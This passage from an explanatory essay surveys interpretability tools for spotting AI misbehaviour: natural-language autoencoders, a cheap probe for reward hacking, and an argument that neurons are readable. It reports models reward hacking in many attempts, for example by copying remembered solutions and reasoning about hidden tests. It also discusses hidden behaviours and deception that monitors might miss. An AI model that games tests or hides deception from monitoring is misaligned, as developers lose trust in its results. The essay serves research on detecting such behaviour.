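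This looks like a concept that the activations contained and the dictionary missed, but the verbalizer might have added it from its own training. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study and might have needed only to detect a chocolate recipe to fill in the rest. A result from a later layer counts against this explanation, because NLAs there mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A verbalizer relying only on its training should have mentioned reward models at both layers.

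The SAE's failure also fits the evidence on training data in earlier sections. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the artificial documents and failed with one trained without them.

NLAs take too much compute to replace SAEs for routine monitoring. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which would be impractical across a whole training run and can be too much even for a single long transcript. It may also miss information that a model can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

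### A probe for cheating

A simpler alternative is to look for one important behavior with a probe that takes little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) does this for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers found it in 50–96% of attempts by three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. Their examples include copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests.

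They found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple artificial code examples. The same basic method had mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues, but this direction was easy to interpret. Text that strongly activated it included a passage about computer makers designing processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later.

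According to Goodfire, the resulting probes detect cases that a language model misses when reading the written reasoning of the model being probed, and they generalize well beyond their training data. Simple examples can therefore be enough to find a direction that also responds to real misbehavior. But Goodfire's title overstates this evidence, because a signal that accompanies cheating need not mean that the model recognizes it as cheating.

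Reward hacking is also much easier to monitor than rare deception. If it occurs in half of all attempts, 98% of the earlier hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.6% for rare deception.

### Are neurons already readable?

Researchers who use these methods assume they need a tool to extract concepts from a model's activity. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the model's own neurons are mostly readable without one. He works at Goodfire and helped develop the idea of superposition, but he now thinks the field adopted it because researchers misread early evidence.

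Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smallest had neurons for broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that lack of space forces unrelated concepts together, because the smallest versions would then have mixed them the most.

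In preliminary results from the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's two poles separately. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues' raters gave the median neuron in their small model a score of 0 out of 14. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

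He explains that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses arise because it gradually comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had combined unrelated things at random.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* supports part of this argument. It describes three ways in which a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, so such a neuron doesn't prove that a model lacks the space to represent each concept separately. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. Elhage and colleagues' toy network also shows that superposition can occur, even if it is less common in large models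 than researchers had believed.

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The same difficulty affects the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

His results also don't apply directly to the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Those dictionaries describe the residual stream, and readable neurons wouldn't make the stream's running totals readable. Researchers might avoid this problem by studying the neurons instead.

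Even then, they could miss deception. A neuron that responds to only one concept can fail to activate on many examples of it, as the brain-science feature did, and a model might represent a lie through several neurons that each seem to represent something else.
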